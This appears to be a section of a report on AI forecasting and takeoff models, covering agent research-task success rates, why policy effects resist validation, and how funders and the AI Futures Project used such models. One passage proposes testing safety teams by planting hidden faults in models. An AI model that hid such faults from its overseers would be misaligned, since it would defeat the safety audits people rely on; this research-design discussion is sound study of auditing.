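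In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that in October its agents completed, without help, about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. Some researchers used as much as $23,000 worth of AI a day.

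Under the takeoff model's simplest rule, if AI did 46% of a company's research work instantly and people did the rest, the work would go about 1.9 times as fast. The real speedup is likely to be smaller, because people have to check the results and longer tasks are harder for AI. Some of the rise since March could also reflect researchers' better choices about which tasks to give an agent. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of research activity.

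These numbers partly support the faster forecasts. The success rate doubled in seven months, which is quick, and a model in which AI contributed nothing to research until the 2030s would already be wrong. The numbers fit less well with a forecast that AI will replace every human researcher in early 2027. An agent that fails three quarters of the time at an important kind of coding leaves a lot for people to do, and the model itself implies that the hardest remaining tasks determine the pace of progress.

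### Why accurate dates don't validate an intervention

An estimate of a law's effect is harder to check against events than a forecast of a single event, such as the date the Automated Coder arrives. The estimate compares what happens with the law to what happens without it, and people can observe only one of the two.

Two models with identical forecasting records can therefore give very different estimates of a policy's effect. Suppose both correctly predict an Automated Coder in June 2028 without any restrictions. In one model, a shortage of compute holds back research, so a cap on research compute delays the milestone by 12 months. In the other, automated researchers easily make up for the missing chips, and the delay is three months. Events before the cap may not show which model is right, because both were fitted to years in which compute and labour grew together.

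Passing the law doesn't settle the question either. If the Automated Coder then arrives in December 2028, the law delayed it by six months if it would otherwise have arrived in June, and not at all if it would have arrived in December anyway. Forecasts of the date without the law are far too inaccurate to tell which is true. If they are typically wrong by 12 months in either direction, measuring the delay to within about four months would take 36 independent worlds with the law. The effect of a 14-day waiting period, estimated at a few weeks, would be too small to detect.

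People's impressions of how much AI speeds up their work are a poor substitute for comparing their work with and without it. In METR's trial, programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. METR's 80% figure is also an estimate of a counterfactual, because it depends on how Anthropic would have done over the past year without AI, which nobody has observed.

Researchers can test the steps inside an intervention model. The estimated delay from holding back a new AI model depends on how much faster research goes with it. A company could measure this by giving the new model to some randomly chosen teams two weeks before the others and comparing how much the two groups get done. If the early teams worked 30% faster, instead of the 6% or so that Lifland's estimate implies, holding the model back for six weeks would set research back nearly ten days instead of two or three.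 A trial like this would miss slower effects, such as changes in which projects a company starts, but it would replace the most important guess in the calculation with a measurement.

The best opportunity to test models of compute caps is an accident that affects some companies and not others, such as a late delivery of chips. Losing half its research compute should slow a company's progress by a little under 30% if labour can partly replace compute, and by 50% if compute is a complete bottleneck. One company's results would be noisy, but several cases might be enough to show which prediction is right. The modellers would need to publish their predictions before seeing the outcome, because otherwise they could adjust their models to fit either result.

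Funders could test the effect of their grants by choosing at random among applicants they consider equally good. Following the funded and unfunded applicants for five years would show how many extra years of research the grants produced, without relying on people's memories of what they would otherwise have done.

The safety-returns curve is the hardest part to test. An AI company could plant hidden faults in several models, give safety teams 10, 30 or 90 days to look for them, and count how many they miss. If the share they miss halves with each extra month, that would give some support to the kind of curve Gan uses. But the results would only cover planted faults in systems that were not trying to hide them. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the missed faults would require another assumption, which this kind of experiment cannot test.

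## How funders and strategists used the models

Funders and campaigners have had to use these models before anyone ran such tests. People can use a model to choose between options, to argue for an option they already favour, or to find exactly where they disagree. It is easy to credit a model with influencing a decision, since nobody can see what people would have chosen without it. A stricter standard is whether someone involved says the model's output changed the choice, and few documented uses meet it.

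### Open Philanthropy and its reports on AI

If models changed any funder's grants, they probably changed those of Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the field while Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson were on its staff writing their reports. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, and its total giving grew by more than half that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

Carlsmith writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that from 2019 a "worldview investigations" team examined the beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's priorities, including whether powerful AI would come soon, how fast it would then improve and how dangerous it would be. The achievements Carlsmith lists are reports rather than grants. The team wanted an outsider who didn't trust the staff to be able to follow the reasoning and either accept it or point out the mistake, as with GiveWell's public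 calculations for malaria nets. It knew that most readers would never check, but thought that its own thinking would be healthier if they could.

Cotra came closer to linking a forecast with spending. When Kokotajlo asked whether it would matter much if everyone moved their median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2032, Cotra (2021) replied in *AMA* that it would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities, and that the organisation was running projects that could convince it of much shorter timelines. Her reply predicted the effect of a different forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast she had already made changed a grant.

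In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that the demand for this research came largely from one leader, Holden Karnofsky. She thinks that under different leadership Open Philanthropy would probably have paid an outside institute to do it, and that the demand faded somewhat after Karnofsky left. If its grants had depended on the models' results, Open Philanthropy would presumably have wanted new results whoever was in charge. Cotra still thinks the work was worthwhile. In The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, which carries the same interview, she says that "having done the homework" changes the details of decisions in ways that can matter a great deal, which could easily be true even if no single grant depended on a report.

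### The argument over what the reports did

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believes the reports did a lot of damage. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he claimed that Cotra's median of about 30 years and Carlsmith's risk of about 5% had effectively controlled the funding. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that MIRI should expect funding decisions to start from roughly those views, and he asked insiders to prove him wrong.

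One commenter with some inside knowledge agreed that "30 years and 10%" was a fair summary of the organisation's beliefs around 2020, but thought those beliefs had little effect on its grants for technical research. Another said the grants would have been very different if the organisation had done whatever was best assuming AI was more than 30 years away and the risk was under 10%. A former leader, who oversaw the AI work until 2022, said that a 10–50% chance of advanced AI by 2036 had seemed more than enough to justify urgent action. He had spent a lot of time on what to fund if AI was ten, five or three years away.

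The reasoning these people describe is sound, although they were defending their own record or their colleagues'. In an invented example, a grant cuts risk by 4 points if AI comes soon and by half a point if it comes late, and the chance that it comes soon is 20%. The short timeline still provides 0.8 of the 1.2 points of expected benefit. A funder whose median forecast for AI is 2050 can therefore sensibly spend most of its money in case AI arrives by 2030.

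The former leader also denied that a better forecast would have led to better grants. Many of the people with the shortest timelines wanted Open Philanthropy to spend more on alignment research and less on policy, and he thinks that following their advice would often have made things worse. He pointed out that a financial trader can decide whether to buy or sell a share, and how to limit losses, without a full probability distribution over its future price.

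The clearest case of a probability estimate affecting a funder's priorities predates all three reports. In 2016, four years before Cotra's model, Karnofsky wrote that he put the chance of advanced AI within 20 years above 10%. He said this belief was important to giving AI risk as high a priority as Open Philanthropy planned to, though he thought AI risk would probably have been a focus area without it.

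Other considerations could matter more than any forecast. According to another commenter, Open Philanthropy wrote that it could have given MIRI anything from $0.5 million to $1.5 million in one grant, and chose the low end because of the signal a larger grant would send.

### Tools that come with warnings

The organisations that built cost-effectiveness tools mostly tell people not to base decisions on the tools alone. The Center for AI Safety says it wants its models to support its strategic decisions without determining them. Its model rated a conference social far above a workshop, but the Center did not conclude that it should drop workshops.

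The same model was more useful for deciding how to run a workshop. The actual workshop cost $110,000 and produced an estimated 360 quality-adjusted research years. A version with $75,000 less in prize money would have produced an estimated 250. The extra prize money therefore made up more than two thirds of the cost but added only about 110 research years, less than a third of the total. Comparing two versions of one programme is more reliable than comparing a workshop with a fellowship, because many of the doubtful assumptions are the same for both versions. The comparison still depends on a rough guess about how many researchers would enter for smaller prizes.

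Rethink Priorities says its tool is inadequate for definitive comparisons. It built the tool mainly to show how the choice of inputs affects the range of possible results, so the tool is useful for locating disagreements.

Some funders may not have time to use these models. Sempere says that grant evaluators usually rely on expert intuition, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the main funds for this kind of work, tends to spend about an hour on each grant. That is too little time to build a model or properly check someone else's. Comparing a grant with a ready-made threshold takes minutes, but only after someone has estimated how much risk the grant removes. Sempere published *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* in 2026, several years after doing the work, and doubted being able to produce it again, having lost the "youthful innocence" to think it worth the effort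 given the idiosyncrasies of funding institutions.

This is the view of one disillusioned modeller, though it fits what former Open Philanthropy staff say about their own decisions. It also suggests that a more accurate model wouldn't necessarily be used more.

### The oil platforms off Santa Barbara

In the documented cases, people also used MTAIR's work to understand AI risk rather than to decide how to spend money. Participants in its workshop used the 2023 model to find weaknesses in Carlsmith's premises, and the AMTAIR project chose it as an example to automate. The team had hoped for something closer to California's Rigs-to-Reefs project, which *A model based approach to AI existential risk* presents as a precedent.

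That dispute was about what to do with huge oil platforms off Santa Barbara once they stopped producing. One possibility was to leave part of each platform in the sea as an artificial reef. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen, marine biologists and government agencies had been deadlocked for decades. A model then shifted the discussion to specific assumptions, objectives and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on the same plan. California's legislature passed it almost unanimously as AB 2503.

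This passes the strict test, because people who saw the process say the model led to the agreement. But some of them make the modelling software, so they have a reason to give the model much of the credit. A similar statement from one of the 22 organisations would be stronger evidence.

The oil platform decision is also a weaker analogy for AI risk than the team hoped. Engineers have removed oil platforms before and can estimate the cost. The parties to that decision wanted different things, and a model can help find an option that most of them can accept. In the debate over AI risk, many people all want to avoid a catastrophe but disagree about how likely one is. The MTAIR team says that one expert may give 15% where another gives 80%, and that gaps like this are unusual in other fields. A model can help identify which premise causes the gap, but it can't supply the missing evidence.

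A narrower negotiation might be a better match, such as one between AI companies and regulators over which computing jobs count towards a compute cap. They would have real data, a limited set of options and different interests.

### From AI 2027 to Plan A

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have reached further into government than the funders' tools have. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look*. This does not show that the scenario changed a policy.

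In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and inspect each other's data centres. In the mid-2030s they pause AI development at systems about as capable as the best human experts, then use those systems to work on alignment.

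Plan A mainly argues for an option that its authors already favoured. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it assumes the government does what they recommend. It therefore can't show how much risk a campaign for the plan would remove, because that also depends on the campaign's chance of success. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably won't listen.

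The main method was "scenario scrutiny", writing out year by year how a plan would work and looking for the point where it breaks down. Kokotajlo has since found one such point himself. Almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China, but he now thinks serious American regulation would probably have to come first and would make a deal more likely. This problem would not have shown up in a takeoff simulator, because the user sets the date each policy begins.

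Quantitative estimates did affect how long a delay the group recommends. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The group estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It then calculates that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the agreement has to achieve its purpose within that time.

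A rough check with Tadepalli's formula, in which the speed of research grows with compute to the power of 0.45, gives a similar answer. A secret project with 1.5% of a country's compute and the same amount of labour would work at about 15% of full speed, so research that would take an open project two years (an invented figure) would take the secret one about 13 years. If inspectors missed 5% of the chips, the research would take less than eight. The estimate of how long the countries can safely wait therefore depends heavily on how many chips inspectors are expected to find.

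Another reason to limit the delay is that arms control agreements tend to collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms may also eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware that is easy to hide. Finally, waiting prolongs other dangers, a trade-off that McAleese and Bostrom modelled. Alexander uses judgement to weigh this trade-off and concludes that the best delay is decades, not centuries.

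No calculation ranks Plan A above its main rivals either. When a reader argued for stopping AI research much more completely, one of the authors replied that Plan S, a stricter option included in the scenario, might even be better. The reader expected somebody to discover an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, which would make controlling data centres useless. Another commenter thought this unlikely because about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on compute. The value of Plan A therefore depends partly on how much research relies on compute, which the builders of takeoff models also disagree about.

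In the pacing debate later that year, forecasters made the best-known estimates after Amodei had announced the measures they were assessing, the six-week delay and the 14-day wait. The estimates could still influence later decisions, such as a government agency's choice of how long a waiting period should be.

### Discipline or false precision

Yudkowsky objects to the Open Philanthropy reports partly because of their numbers. He thinks saying "I don't know" is better than giving a wrong number. He compares the situation to a ship that has hit an iceberg. Someone is shouting for the passengers to get to the lifeboats when a man in an expensive suit announces that his expert analysis gives a 10% chance of the ship sinking as early as next week. The passengers relax because a percentage from a serious-looking person sounds like knowledge.

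People can also keep debating an estimate after its author has changed it. Carlsmith had raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10% by May 2022, but Yudkowsky was still attacking the 5% figure in December 2025. People who depend on a funder may adopt its estimates. To try to prevent this, Open Philanthropy sometimes refused to tell grantees what it believed, which one grantee remembers finding frustrating.

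Commenters in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* also disagreed about how far a weak model should change anyone's mind. A shaky argument for 2050 should change nothing if people would produce it whatever the true date was, but it should triple the odds of 2050 if they are three times as likely to produce it when 2050 is right. Cotra's comparison with the brain assumes that human inventions lag behind nature's by a roughly similar factor in different fields. One defender of her report admitted that the support for this was an eight-page document, but thought that even a rough argument could reasonably change people's views a lot when they had almost nothing else to go on. He would not have adopted the report's probabilities directly, and would have looked for actions that also made sense on other timelines.

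Explicit numbers let other people find the mistakes in a forecast. Cotra reported that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. For transformative AI, she assumed the compute needed would halve more slowly, every two to three and a half years. Any reader could see the gap and enter a faster rate. Readers couldn't have found the same error if she had written only "probably around the middle of the century."

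Kokotajlo changed each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought right and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same model can produce either 2030 or 2050, people start with an intuition and then look for inputs that match it. Kokotajlo remembers the spreadsheet changing his intuitions, although he agrees that intuitions still play a central role in his models. If his memory is right, this is one of the few documented cases of a model changing the mind of an influential person, who later led the work on *AI 2027*.

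The spreadsheet also helped Cotra and Kokotajlo see why they disagreed. Cotra distinguished three kinds of disagreement: those about facts, which research can often settle; those about a model's structure, which people can usually resolve through argument; and those about how much weight to give competing considerations. She thought she and Kokotajlo disagreed mostly about weight, because she took more seriously the possibility that AI would have to learn from very long tasks, which would require far more compute. She warned that disagreements of this kind are slow to resolve and that an argument that persuades one person may not persuade another.

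People who avoid numbers still make forecasts. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and in 2022 had made a remark implying a similar date. Neither was entirely serious, so nobody can fairly grade them. Cotra's forecasts can be graded, and her forecast of training costs was far closer than that of superforecasters, who in 2022 expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million.

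Explicit numbers seem most useful as inputs that people can dispute, and most harmful as headlines. Kokotajlo now thinks that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title than *AI 2027*. Plan A has a similar problem with everyone's annual payment from AI profits, which rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. An economist can use those figures to calculate and dispute the expected 64-fold increase, but a voter who remembers only the $1.6 million will greatly overestimate how much anyone knows about 2035.
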